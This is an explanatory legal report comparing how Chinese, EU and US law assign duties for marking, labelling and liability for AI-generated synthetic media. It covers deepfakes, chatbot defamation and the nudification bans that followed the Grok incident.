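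Providers cannot always wait for a notice of infringement before acting. The drafters left out an article on obvious infringement, but the court's adjudication committee, which reviewed the draft, didn't want companies to profit without responsibility. According to the *People's Court Daily*, the committee would not rule out using Article 1197 of the Civil Code, which makes a service jointly liable if it knew or should have known that a user was infringing someone's rights and did nothing. A dubbing app that sells hundreds of clips in the voice of the same famous actress would be an obvious candidate for this liability.

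Under Article 8, a victim who cannot wait for a trial can ask for an injunction if AI content threatens harm that would be hard to repair. The *China Youth Daily*'s *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件* (2026) reports the Supreme People's Court's own example, a person whose face appears in a fabricated sexual rumour. A court can order the user to stop and order platforms and AI service providers to take measures. Judges should also support claims for punitive damages from buyers of the plasters if the seller's use of AI to fake a celebrity endorsement amounts to fraud.

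In copyright cases, defendants can't escape liability by arguing that AI made the content. Li Jian, who heads the court's intellectual property division, said that liability must match a party's ability to control and its duty of care. Judges should consider what part each party played in generating the content, who supplied the training data, what precautions each took and who profited. The rights holder must first show that the system produced content that closely resembles the protected work. A developer that denies infringement must then provide evidence of its training data, its training process and how the model works.

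Because opinions differed too much, the court left open two of the largest copyright questions: whether AI output can have copyright, and whether training on protected works without permission is lawful.

According to the *People's Court Daily*'s *以人为本智能向善* (2026), judges can find a developer not liable if it offers code modules free under an open-source licence and has disclosed their functions and security risks. Shen Weixing of Tsinghua University, interviewed in 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判"标尺"！* (2026), justifies this on the ground that the developer cannot control what others do later. The same reasoning would cover publishers of open-weight models, but the exemption refers to code modules, and it is unclear whether a complete trained model counts as one.

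### What autonomy changes

Article 3 lists autonomy among the factors but does not specify whether greater autonomy increases or reduces responsibility. In the commentary *规则转译* (2026), Sun Haoliang, a vice president of Northwest University of Political Science and Law, reads the factors together as marking the limits of the duty of care for developers, providers and users. Sun sees them as a safeguard against liability heavy enough to hold back innovation, but doesn't discuss how greater autonomy affects responsibility.

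One argument is that the more a system decides for itself, the less its user can foresee, so the user is less at fault and the provider should bear more of the responsibility. The provider can reply that it couldn't foresee the particular output either, and that the Hangzhou court did not require accurate answers because outputs are unpredictable.

The first argument seems stronger, because the provider chooses how much freedom to give the system and can limit it. The copyright cases fit this reading. According to Li and colleagues, the Guangzhou court held the website directly liable because its system had generated the pictures autonomously at users' request. In Hangzhou, where users had uploaded the pictures and trained the add-ons, the platform was liable only for contributing to the infringement. But these are two cases from different courts, and neither court was applying Article 3.

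The Opinions treat physical products separately. Sun explains that judges deciding whether a product such as a self-driving car is defective should consider its ability to learn and how much control the user has over it. Shen describes the rule for cars with driver assistance as shared responsibility between human and machine, in which each party pays according to its share of the blame, or equally if nobody can work out the shares. This rule would also be workable for synthetic media that a user and an autonomous system produce together, but the Opinions do not extend it to such media.

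### Regulatory roles or actual control?

Courts do not decide liability by the CAC's roles alone, because companies in the same role have had different results. Four of the defendants ran services with AI from another firm or material from their users. The face-swap company and the bookkeeping app lost because of their own actions, such as collecting the blogger's videos or recommending the celebrity's double. The company that bought the actor's cloned voice had no say in how the supplier made it, and owed no damages.

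The exception is the Guangzhou website, which could not retrain the model it used. The court still applied the CAC's definition of a provider and held the site liable for the infringement. The site did have some control, since it could have blocked the word "Ultraman". A judge who follows the Opinions would now have to consider that control before finding fault.

Besides control, profit is a recurring factor in the decisions, including those about the bookseller and the digital marketplace. Liang, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, expects companies with more control and more commercial benefit to face a higher duty of care.

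Courts still draw on the regulatory rules as a standard of careful behaviour in private claims. The Hangzhou court used the generative AI measures to classify the chatbot as a service and to decide what its provider owed users, and it counted the company's completed filing in its favour. Compliance doesn't guarantee success, and the platform that wrongly flagged a human's comment lost even though it produced its algorithm filing.

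The regulatory duty to screen content goes further than the duty under private law. In the Hangzhou Ultraman case, the court held that providers have no general duty to screen everything in advance, and Article 7 of the Opinions mostly requires them to act after receiving a notice. A dubbing app that never checks uploads could therefore face a regulator's order but owe the actress nothing, unless the infringement was too obvious to miss.

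Judging companies by how much control they had is fairer to small ones than judging them by their legal role. Cheng Zijiao of the *Beijing News*, in *最高法为AI划红线，划出创新的确定性* (2026), argues that blanket strict liability would crush open-source communities and small developers before it hurt large firms. But a company can look up its role before it launches, while it may not learn how much control a judge thinks it had until after someone sues.

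Control is also hard for an outsider to prove. The victim sees a clip or an answer, while the companies hold the logs, instructions and training records. The Opinions address this with a rule on evidence. If a party holds documents or electronic data and refuses without good reason to produce them, the judge can accept the other side's claim that the material would have harmed the refusing party's case. This rule works against a model maker or platform that is a defendant. But if the landlord sues only the company behind the tenants' chatbot, its founders can't hand over training records they never had, and the model maker that has them is not a defendant.

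## How does the European Union divide the same duties?

Unlike China's generative AI measures, the European Union's AI Act distinguishes the company that makes a model from the company that builds a service on it. It also gives businesses that use AI their own duty to label deepfakes, but places almost no duties on private users. The Act is a regulation, so it binds companies in all member states without national legislation. Providers outside the EU must also comply if people in the EU use their systems' output.

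### Providers, deployers and private people

An EU provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, unless the use is personal and non-professional. A general-purpose model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and other firms can build it into their products. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XII* reproduces these definitions from Article 3 of the Act.

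According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), for an agent built on another firm's general-purpose model, EU law regulates the model and the system separately, and the two may have different providers.

Suppose the plaster seller, the dubbing app and the actress were all in France. The app's operator would be a provider under EU law because it offers the app under its own name, even though it did not train the model. The plaster seller would be a deployer. Its employee would not be a separate deployer, because staff who follow a company's instructions act for the company, as do freelancers who work under its responsibility and control, according to the European Commission's questions and answers, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

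The maker of the speech model is harder to classify. The Act treats API access as one way of putting a model on the market, so the maker would be a model provider, whereas in China it is the provider of a generative AI service. But a model that only turns text into speech may be too narrow to count as general-purpose. In that case, its maker would have no duties under the Act for this advertisement unless it also sold a finished product under its own name.

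If the seller hires an advertising agency, the seller may not have a deployer's duties either. Under the Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), as summarised by the law firm Slaughter and May, a deployer is whoever takes responsibility for the decision to use the system and for how it is used, including its output. Another law firm, Mishcon de Reya, says a client that commissions an advert without controlling how the agency uses AI is not a deployer. This gives clients a reason not to ask how their agencies use AI. The Beijing Internet Court took a stricter line in its private-law ruling on the bookseller, holding it liable partly because it could have checked the influencer's videos.

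The Act does not cover private people who make deepfakes and post them on social media, but someone who regularly earns money that way is a deployer. The exemption for personal use was narrower in the Commission's May 2026 draft guidelines. The legal publisher Conventus Law noted that, under the draft, sharing a deepfake of a local mayor online to criticise the mayor's policies would not have counted as personal use. The Commission's answers on the final guidelines describe the exemption without that limit.

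The exemption spares regulators from policing millions of private accounts. But many of the most hurtful deepfakes come from people who know the victim and have no business motive. The user who put a colleague's face on a nightclub dancer would have no labelling duty in the EU.

### Article 50, paragraph by paragraph

The duties for synthetic media are in Article 50. The table follows the current text on the European Commission's *Article 50* page.

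| Paragraph | Who | Duty | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | EU provider | Design systems that interact directly with people so that they know they are dealing with AI | Where this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person |
| 2 | EU provider | Mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format, so that it is detectable as AI output | Help with standard editing; no substantial change to the input |
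| 3 | Deployer | Tell people when an emotion recognition or biometric categorisation system is operating on them | Lawful uses against crime |
| 4 | Deployer | Disclose deepfakes, and AI text published to inform the public on matters of public interest | Lighter disclosure for evidently artistic or satirical work; text that has had human review or editorial control, if someone holds editorial responsibility |
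| 5 | Both | Give this information clearly and accessibly, at the latest at the first interaction or exposure | None |
| 6 | Both | Comply with other transparency duties in EU and national law as well | None |
| 7 | Commission | Encourage codes of practice, and set common rules if a code proves inadequate | None |

Paragraphs 1, 2 and 4 also have exceptions for lawful uses against crime. Paragraph 3 has little to do with synthetic media.

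The first paragraph covers the tenants' chatbot and places the duty on its four founders, who are its provider under EU law. It does not cover a system that only exchanges data with other machines.

The marking duty in paragraph 2 is wider but looser than China's. It covers text, for which the CAC decided that hidden marks were still too difficult, but EU providers have to meet the standard only "as far as this is technically feasible", taking costs into account. The paragraph also doesn't prescribe what the mark must contain. The mark in a Chinese file includes the name of the service that generated it and a reference number, while an EU mark can comply by showing only that AI made the content. An investigator who found the plaster advertisement in France might learn that the voice was synthetic but not which app generated it.

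The Commission's guidelines exclude some output from paragraph 2, including source code, very short strings of characters, and material used only inside a closed production process, such as film-making, unless it is the final output. They also allow a narrow exemption for some output that businesses supply to each other.

Paragraph 4 depends on what counts as a deepfake. The content must closely resemble a person, object, place or event that exists or could plausibly have existed, and it must falsely appear authentic. Whether it appears authentic depends partly on the audience and what it expects, so special effects in a feature film usually do not qualify. The plaster advertisement clearly does, because buyers are meant to believe that the actress is speaking.

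The seller must disclose this with a label that people can see or hear. The app's hidden mark isn't enough, because viewers would need software to read it. The rule for text is much narrower. A chatbot's product description for the plasters needs no label, but an unreviewed AI article on the safety of painkillers does need one. Checking the spelling would not count as human review.

In the EU, the app has no duty to put a visible label on the advertisement. The deployer has that duty from the start, whereas in China it passes to the customer only on request. The EU rule lets a careful advertiser choose a suitable label, but a dishonest one has only the hidden mark to remove.

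### Passing information down the chain

The CAC can ask the four founders of the tenants' chatbot about training data they have never seen. EU law handles this problem better. The European Commission's text of *Article 53* requires the provider of a general-purpose model to document its training, testing and evaluation, and to give that documentation to the authorities on request. The provider must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits and to meet their own obligations.

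Annex XII of the AI Act lists the minimum information that the maker of a general-purpose model must give to companies that build the model into their own systems. It includes the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policy, licence, input and output formats, and the type and origin of its training data. The list doesn't mention marking. But a company that must mark its output under Article 50 could argue that it needs to know whether the model already adds a watermark, because the information must enable it to comply with the Act.

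Open-source publishers don't have to supply these documents if they release the weights, architecture and usage information, unless the model poses "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. A small company building on an exempt model therefore has no right to the documentation it could demand from the provider of a closed model.

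Fine-tuning rarely shifts these duties, because a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider only in exceptional cases, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. The four founders, with their twenty thousand tenancy disputes, would use far less. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) separates fine-tuners and integrators from model providers and deployers, but the Act has no fine-tuner or integrator role, and an integrator will usually be the system's provider.

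Information from the model provider may be less useful when the system acts on its own. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt argue in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that agents widen the existing gaps in knowledge between model providers, system providers and deployers.

Another provision, Article 25, moves the provider's duties from one company to another. As the European Commission's *Article 25* page sets out, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of these things:

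- puts its own name on the system;
- substantially modifies it;
- changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk.

The original provider is then no longer the system's provider, but must still supply documentation, warnings about known faults and technical access. It can avoid this duty by specifying in advance that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

Article 25 would be a useful model for synthetic media, but it seldom applies because most image, voice and video tools are not meant for high-risk uses such as screening job applicants or assessing credit. One exception is a general video generator that someone repackages as a tool for swaying voters, since the Act's high-risk list covers systems intended to influence elections. However, Article 25 will not apply to the listed uses until 2 December 2027. A firm that sells the dubbing app under its own brand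 will instead usually be a provider under the ordinary definition.

### What applies in December 2026

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, when the European Commission's AI Office and national authorities also began enforcing the Act, according to the Commission. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to comply with the marking duty. Deployers got no extension, so the plaster seller would have had to label the advertisement from August. Content made before 2 August needs no label.

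Fines for breaching Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two amounts. A plaster seller with a turnover of €2 million would face at most €60,000. By contrast, China's deep synthesis provisions have no penalty for users.

National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement. The AI Office supervises a system if one corporate group made both the system and the general-purpose model behind it, or if the system is part of a very large online platform. Its exclusive powers do not cover outside customers, so if an advertiser breaks the rules using such a system, the AI Office deals with the provider and a national authority deals with the advertiser.

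The Commission also has a voluntary code of practice on marking and labelling, which independent experts wrote. One section is for providers and the other for deployers. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have judged the code adequate, so signatories can use it to demonstrate compliance, though signing doesn't create a legal presumption that they comply. Companies that don't sign must show that their own measures work, and may get more requests for information.

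According to the Commission, 266 organisations had signed by 18 November 2026. Of these, 103 signed the section for providers and 219 the section for deployers, so 56 signed both. Signatories to the provider section include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, as well as Synthesia, which makes AI video presenters, and the voice-cloning company Resemble.ai. Makers of models and marking tools can sign this section even though the marking duty doesn't bind them. Advertising firms, including several McCann offices and Dentsu, have signed the deployer section.

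The list is missing some of the most important companies, including xAI, whose chatbot Grok caused the EU's largest deepfake scandal of the year, and the Chinese companies ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. Lenovo has signed both sections.

### Grok and the ban on nudification

Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X asked the chatbot Grok to undress women in photographs that other people had posted, and Grok published the altered pictures in its replies. At the time, Elon Musk's company xAI made the model, ran the chatbot and owned X, so it could have stopped the pictures at every stage. China's deep synthesis provisions would have divided the duties among three roles.

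Worldwide outrage over the pictures led EU lawmakers to agree to ban such systems, according to Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI 'nudifier' apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026). Michael McNamara, who helped steer the law through the European Parliament, said the apps overwhelmingly affect women. The ban is part of the Digital Omnibus and has applied since 2 December 2026. It covers realistic images, video or audio that depict an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material.

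The ban applies differently to providers and deployers. A provider must not put a system on the market if its intended purpose is to make this material. The same applies if the material is a foreseeable and reproducible result without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent it and to correct reported misuse. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system to make this material, so an advertising agency that makes product pictures with a badly protected image generator does not break it.

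Grok's makers would fall under the second test for providers, since a general chatbot is not designed for undressing people, but the result was foreseeable after the first reports. The ban might not have covered all the pictures, though. The preamble excludes partly nude images that do not reveal intimate parts, and many users had asked Grok to put women in bikinis.

Private users are a larger gap. The ban on use applies to deployers, and someone who digitally undresses a classmate in a photograph for personal reasons isn't one. Criminal law has to cover such cases. Directive (EU) 2024/1385 requires member states, by June 2027, to make it a crime to produce such images without consent and then spread them, if this is likely to cause serious harm. The member of the Beijing photography group who turned another member's picture into a revealing cartoon would fall outside the ban both as a private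 user and because the preamble excludes cartoonish depictions. The Beijing court could hold that person liable under ordinary private law, and the EU ban leaves similar national claims intact.

The ban contains the strictest consent rule of the three sets of duties described so far. If an AI system is meant for making intimate images, its safeguards should include reliable ways to collect and demonstrate the depicted person's consent, whereas a Chinese face-swap app only has to prompt its user to obtain consent.

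A provider that breaks the ban can face a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover. The AI Office would supervise Grok on both possible grounds, since the same group makes the model and the system, and the system is part of X, a very large platform.

### Platforms and product liability

Platforms' duties come from the Digital Services Act of 2022. The AI Act does not make them label what their users upload. A company does not become a deployer merely by spreading AI content, and the guidelines only "strongly encourage" hosting services to preserve marks, as Mishcon de Reya notes.

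Under that law, a hosting service is not liable for what users post unless it knows the content is illegal and fails to act quickly. Member states can't require it to monitor everything. It must have a way for anyone to report illegal content, and most platforms must let users appeal against removals, which the Chinese labelling measures do not require. The actress could report the plaster advertisement, and the platform would have to decide on the report. The platform must also show viewers on whose behalf a paid advertisement appears and who paid for it, which might help her find the seller faster than metadata would.

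Under the Digital Services Act, platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce the risks their services create, and pay for independent audits. They should consider measures such as marking deepfakes prominently and giving users a tool to declare them. Marking deepfakes comes close to the Chinese duty to put a notice beside AI content, but the platform can choose other measures if they reduce the risk. Where a platform has built an AI system into its service, authorities should look first at its risk assessment, measures and audits under this law, although the AI Office can still investigate afterwards. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed the risks of adding Grok.

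Injured people may also have a claim under the revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including cloud software, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for harm caused by defects without proof of fault. The maker of a defective component is also liable if the component made the whole product defective, so a model maker could be directly liable to someone who has never dealt with it. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

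The Hangzhou court, by contrast, treated a chatbot as a service and required the user to prove fault. This difference matters less for synthetic media because the directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data, but not harm to reputation, invasion of privacy or income lost because of a faked endorsement. Its preamble also excludes information as such, so it is unclear whether a chatbot's false answer is a defect. The directive would help a user who developed diagnosed depression because of an AI companion more than it would help the actress.

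In 2025 the Commission withdrew a separate proposal on civil liability for AI, which left such claims mostly to national law. Consumer law can fill part of the gap. The law firm Reed Smith warns that a missing AI label in an advertisement could count as a misleading omission. It also reports that scrutiny of synthetic content has so far come mainly from consumer and data protection authorities.

### The five duties compared

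| Duty | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-readable marking | Service provider, with its name or code and a content number; platforms add their own | EU provider, in a form it chooses |
| Visible labelling | Service provider by default, then the user who publishes and the platform | Professional deployer, for deepfakes and some texts |
| Identity checks | Service provider, for all users of publishing services | No general duty; online marketplaces must identify traders |
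| Consent of the person shown | Provider and technical supporter prompt the user, who must obtain it | Data protection and national law; a specific rule for intimate images |
| Review and removal | Service provider screens inputs and outputs | Platforms act on reports; the largest also manage risks |

The EU's lack of an identity check has the largest practical effect. The Chinese dubbing app can connect the recording to a verified customer, while a French app can accept an e-mail address and a prepaid card. The EU's approach protects people with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as a satirist or an employee exposing a fraud. But it also weakens the deployer's labelling duty, because a regulator can't fine a deployer it can't identify. The Digital Services Act partly solves this for paid advertisements and marketplace sales, but it helps much less if the seller posts the clip from an ordinary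 account.

The two systems also protect against different failures. If the plaster seller forgets the label, the app or the platform can still add one in China, while viewers in the EU may see no label until someone complains. But if the seller deliberately ignores the duty, the EU can fine it directly, while a Chinese regulator would need another law, such as the one on advertising.

The EU and China divide these duties most differently when content is generated. China requires the dubbing app to check the script and the recording before anyone hears them. In the EU, the app has to mark the recording and handle the actress's voice data lawfully, but the AI Act doesn't require it to review the script or ask whether she agreed.

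## How does the United States divide them?

No federal statute in the United States assigns separate duties to model makers, service providers, platforms and users of synthetic media. A company's duties depend on the harm its content does and the states it operates in. Congress has legislated on one such harm, the publication of intimate images without the subject's consent. California requires hidden marks in AI-made pictures, sound and video. Elsewhere, victims and regulators rely mostly on older law on negligence, defamation, misleading advertising and the commercial use of someone's identity.

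Under that older law, a federal appeals court in 1988 allowed the singer Bette Midler to sue over a Ford commercial in which another singer imitated her voice. An actress whose cloned voice is used to sell plasters in California could bring the same kind of claim against the seller. A claim against the dubbing app or the model maker would be harder, because neither used the voice to sell plasters.

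### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a crime to publish certain intimate images and requires platforms to remove them. It covers both genuine pictures and "digital forgeries". Knowingly publishing a forgery of an adult online is a crime if four conditions hold:

- The person shown did not consent to the publication.
- That person had not voluntarily exposed what the image shows in a public or commercial setting.
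- The content is not a matter of public concern.
- The publisher meant to cause harm, or the publication did cause harm, which can be psychological, financial or reputational.

When a forgery depicts a child, prosecutors must instead prove that the defendant intended to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or had a sexual purpose. The maximum prison term is two years for images of adults and three for images of children. Agreeing to the making of an image does not count as agreeing to its publication.

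The crime covers only forgeries that a reasonable person could not tell from a genuine picture, so it would not cover the revealing cartoon in the Beijing group chat case. It also would not cover the clip of the colleague as a nightclub dancer, because the clip shows nothing intimate. Making a forgery and keeping it is not a crime under the Act, though threatening to publish one can be.

The Act extends an older defence to this crime. The defence protects firms that only provide access to a network they do not control. It excludes anyone who creates the content, so the operator of an app that undresses people in photographs could not use it. Prosecutors would still have to show that the operator knowingly published the picture, and an operator whose app only returns the file to the customer has arguably not published it.

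The removal duty has applied since 19 May 2026. It binds "covered platforms", public services that mainly host users' content or that regularly publish intimate images without consent. The person shown sends a signed request that identifies the image, gives contact details and states a good-faith belief that it was published without consent. The platform then has 48 hours to take the image down and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The law firm Orrick considers it unclear which efforts count as reasonable (*Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online*, 2026).

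A platform risks a penalty if it leaves an unlawful picture up, but it is not liable for removing a lawful one in good faith, and the Act gives the uploader no right to object. Most platforms will therefore probably remove nearly everything that someone reports, including some lawful pictures.

The Act imposes no duty on model makers as such. A firm that trains an image model is subject to it only if the firm also runs a covered platform or publishes a forbidden image itself.

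### Enforcement since May 2026

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, enforces the removal duty. A week before the duty took effect, the agency wrote to at least 15 large technology companies. On the day it took effect, the FTC (2026) opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignore valid requests or have no process for receiving them. On 20 May it warned a dozen more firms. Orrick also reports that federal prosecutors in New York announced the arrest of two people for violating the Act.

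The dozen firms all sold "nudify" tools, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a sexualised image. The FTC said they appeared to be breaking the law because they had no process for victims to request removal. It told each firm that its letter was not a formal finding, and warned of penalties of up to $53,088 per violation.

The warnings therefore treated the makers of these tools as platforms. On this theory, a nudify company could meet its duty by adding a request form and removing reported pictures within 48 hours, and keep selling the tool. The TAKE IT DOWN Act does not forbid offering such a tool, though the FTC might use its wider powers against unfair business practices to act against the tool itself.

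The FTC was still asking the public for complaints in September. Its *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) tells victims to report a platform that has not removed an image or answered within 48 hours.

### California's hidden marks

The closest American counterpart to China's labelling measures is the California AI Transparency Act. Its first duties took effect on 2 August 2026, but the state rewrote them in Senate Bill 1000, which became law on 30 September with immediate effect (text in CalMatters, 2026).

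| Subject | 2 August to 30 September 2026 | Since 30 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is a "covered provider" | Whoever produces a generative AI system that is open to the public in California and has more than a million monthly users | Whoever produces such a system, however few people use it |
| Visible label | Provider must offer users the option | No duty |
| Hidden mark | Provider's name, system's name and version, time and date, unique identifier | The same, plus whether the system created or altered the content |
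| Checking tool | Free tool that detects the provider's own content | Free tool that reads the marks; another company can supply it |
| Licensees | Contract clause, then revocation | Notice, then termination or a warning |

California's duty to mark covers pictures, video and sound but not text, so the tenants' chatbot would have nothing to mark. "Minor modifications" such as cropping, resizing and removing background noise are also exempt. A provider must make the mark permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, as far as is technically feasible. The Chinese standard has looser requirements for the mark, and it has no fields for the date or the system's version. But California's mark is less useful for finding a culprit, because nobody has to keep a log that connects its identifier to a customer.

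The Act is less clear about who must add the mark to the plaster recording. It defines a provider as a person who "creates, codes, or otherwise produces" the system, and it defines a system partly by its training data. This suggests that the provider is the maker of the speech model. But if the model maker sells access only to other businesses, its system may not be open to the public. The dubbing app is open to the public, but its operator did not train a model. A court could resolve this by treating the app and the model as one system that the two companies produced together, or by treating the app as a new system.

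California dropped the visible label on purpose. Josh Becker, the senator behind both the original law and the 2026 bill, argued that visible labels lead people to assume that anything unlabelled is authentic and anything labelled is suspect. *SB 1000* (2026), an analysis for legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, sets out this reasoning and lists no opponents of the bill. China's regulators met a similar problem with graded notices, from "is" to "may be" to "suspected". In California, a viewer who doubts the plaster advertisement has to upload it to a checking tool, and a tool that reads only one company's marks is little help if the viewer doesn't know which company's system made the clip.

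Platforms will do part of that work from 1 January 2027, under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025). It covers social media, file-sharing and mass messaging services and search engines with more than 2 million monthly users. These platforms must detect marks that follow widely adopted standards, tell users when this information is available and let them inspect it. Where technically feasible, they must not knowingly remove it. Unlike Chinese platforms, they do not have to ask uploaders whether AI made a clip or label unmarked clips they suspect are AI-made. From 2028, makers of cameras and phones must build in marks for genuine recordings, which may in time make unmarked clips look more doubtful.

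Anyone who breaks the Act faces a civil penalty of $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation for providers, large platforms and device makers. A provider that left out its marks for 30 days could owe $150,000. The Attorney General, city attorneys and county counsel can sue under the Act, but the actress can't. The plaster seller has no duty under the Act, even if it strips the mark before posting the video.

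### The licence mechanism

California's legislators also tried to impose duties through the contract between a model maker and its customers. The original rule, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.3*, required a provider to bind each licensee by contract to keep the system able to add the hidden mark. If the provider learned that a licensee had removed this ability, it had to revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee had to stop using the system.

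The 2026 bill replaced this with a longer procedure:

1. On granting a licence, the provider notifies the licensee of its obligations under the Act.
2. If the provider knows that an identifiable licensee has modified the system so that it no longer complies, it has 72 hours either to end the licence or to send the licensee a notice.
3. A licensee that receives a notice has 96 hours to repair the system or stop using it, and to report to the provider which it did.
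4. If no report arrives, or the licensee reports that it did neither, the provider must report the licensee to the Attorney General.

Suppose the dubbing app runs its own licensed copy of the speech model and switches off the mark, and the model maker finds out at noon on a Monday. The model maker must act by noon on Thursday. If it waits until then to send a notice, the app has until noon the following Monday to restore the mark. Unmarked recordings could circulate for a week before the state has any reason to know about them. But a customer who broke the marking function by accident no longer loses its product without a chance to fix it.

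China's labelling measures don't make a supplier answerable in this way for what its customer does to the mark. But the Californian procedure starts only when the provider "knows", and the bill expressly frees providers from any duty to monitor or investigate their licensees, so a model maker that never checks need never send a notice.

Other customers may fall outside the procedure. An app that calls the model through an API and deletes the metadata from the returned files has not clearly modified the system. Someone who downloads an open-weight model anonymously cannot be identified. For open-weight models, the state relies on the download sites, which from January 2027 must not knowingly offer a system that doesn't add the marks.

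### Does Section 230 protect a model maker?

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, protects online services from most liability for what other people post. A court may not treat a service as the publisher or speaker of information that "another information content provider" supplied. The law defines a provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. A video platform that carries the plaster advertisement has strong protection against a defamation claim, but the law does not protect the seller who made it.

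It is unsettled whether the company behind a generative model is in the platform's position or the seller's. The argument for protection is that the user writes the prompt, other people wrote the training data, and the model is a tool that combines the two. The argument against is that the model composes sentences or pictures that nobody supplied, so its operator is at least partly responsible for creating them.

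The second argument is stronger where the harmful part comes from the model. In a 2008 case about the housing website Roommates.com, a federal appeals court asked whether the service had materially contributed to what made the content unlawful. A tenant who asks the chatbot to polish a paragraph calling the landlord a convict has supplied the libel, but if the chatbot invents the conviction in answer to a neutral question, only the system contributed it. During the Supreme Court's hearing in *Gonzalez v. Google* in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI which generates new content goes beyond what Section 230 protects, but the Court decided the case without interpreting the statute.

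Two important chatbot rulings in 2025 were decided on other questions. In Georgia, a court dismissed a radio host's defamation claim against OpenAI, whose chatbot had invented an accusation of embezzlement. The court relied on the warnings users had seen and the absence of fault or damage, much as the Hangzhou court did with the chatbot that promised compensation. In Florida, a federal judge allowed a mother to sue Character.AI after the death of her son, who had talked with its chatbots for months. The judge was not yet prepared to treat the chatbot's output as speech. She also let claims proceed against Google as the alleged maker of a component, which matters to any firm whose model runs inside another company's app. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeal court will review her reasoning in this case.

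Section 230 does not limit federal criminal law, so it can't shield anyone from prosecution under the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The Act's removal duty for platforms is civil, and the law firm Proskauer has asked whether it is another exception to Section 230. Courts will probably have to read it as one, because otherwise the duty would have almost no effect on the platforms Congress wrote it for.

A further exception applies to intellectual property, and appeals courts disagree on whether that covers a state-law right to control the commercial use of one's face or voice. The federal appeals court in Philadelphia held in 2021 that it does, and allowed a television newsreader to sue Facebook over an advertisement that used her photograph. The federal appeals court for California had earlier limited the exception to federal intellectual property. The actress might therefore be able to sue the video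 platform in Pennsylvania but not in Los Angeles.

### State deepfake laws and free speech

State laws fill some of the gaps, each covering a different subject. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 protects a person's voice from unauthorised commercial use. It also makes firms liable for offering tools whose main purpose is to imitate voices without permission, so it could cover a specialised voice-cloning app. New York requires advertisers to disclose "synthetic performers", but its definition excludes recognisable real people. The plaster video would therefore not need a notice, although an advertisement with an invented spokesperson would.

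Many such laws restrict what people can publish, so they must comply with the First Amendment, which protects speech from government interference. Courts presume that a law restricting speech because of its content is invalid unless the state proves that the law is narrowly drawn to serve a compelling interest. The Assembly committee's analysis describes two California election laws from 2024. AB 2655 required large platforms to remove or label certain content in the months before an election, and AB 2839 prohibited people from distributing certain deceptively altered election material. In August 2025 a federal judge, John Mendez, held that Section 230 blocked AB 2655 and that AB 2839 violated the First Amendment.

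Minnesota's nudification law is a harder test because it regulates the tool. Kosseff (2026), in *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment*, explains that the state's attorney general can seek up to $500,000 each time a company lets a user "access, download, or use" a service that nudifies images. The company is strictly liable, whereas the EU's ban does not cover providers of general tools with reasonable safeguards.

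The law took effect on 1 August 2026, and xAI, the maker of Grok, challenged it. In September, a district judge refused to suspend it, finding that xAI had waited too long and had not shown irreparable harm. On 2 October, the federal appeals court in St. Louis blocked the law while the case continues, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). Minnesota's lawyers allege that products such as Grok generate a "staggering amount" of child sexual abuse material. xAI argues that Grok has rigorous protections, and it has begun to sue users who evade them.

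The commentator Masnick (2026) condemns both the apps and xAI's conduct but considers the law "ridiculously overbroad" and clearly unconstitutional. A 1959 Supreme Court decision helps xAI. It struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that punished booksellers for stocking obscene books even if they didn't know what was in them. The Court reasoned that under such a rule sellers would stock only what they had read, and the public would lose lawful books too. A company that faces half a million dollars for each failure might likewise disable all editing of photographs of people. Minnesota can reply that a bookseller only carries what someone else wrote, while an image generator makes the picture itself. Kosseff expects the case to help settle what state of mind an AI company must have before a state can hold it liable.

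### Federal pre-emption

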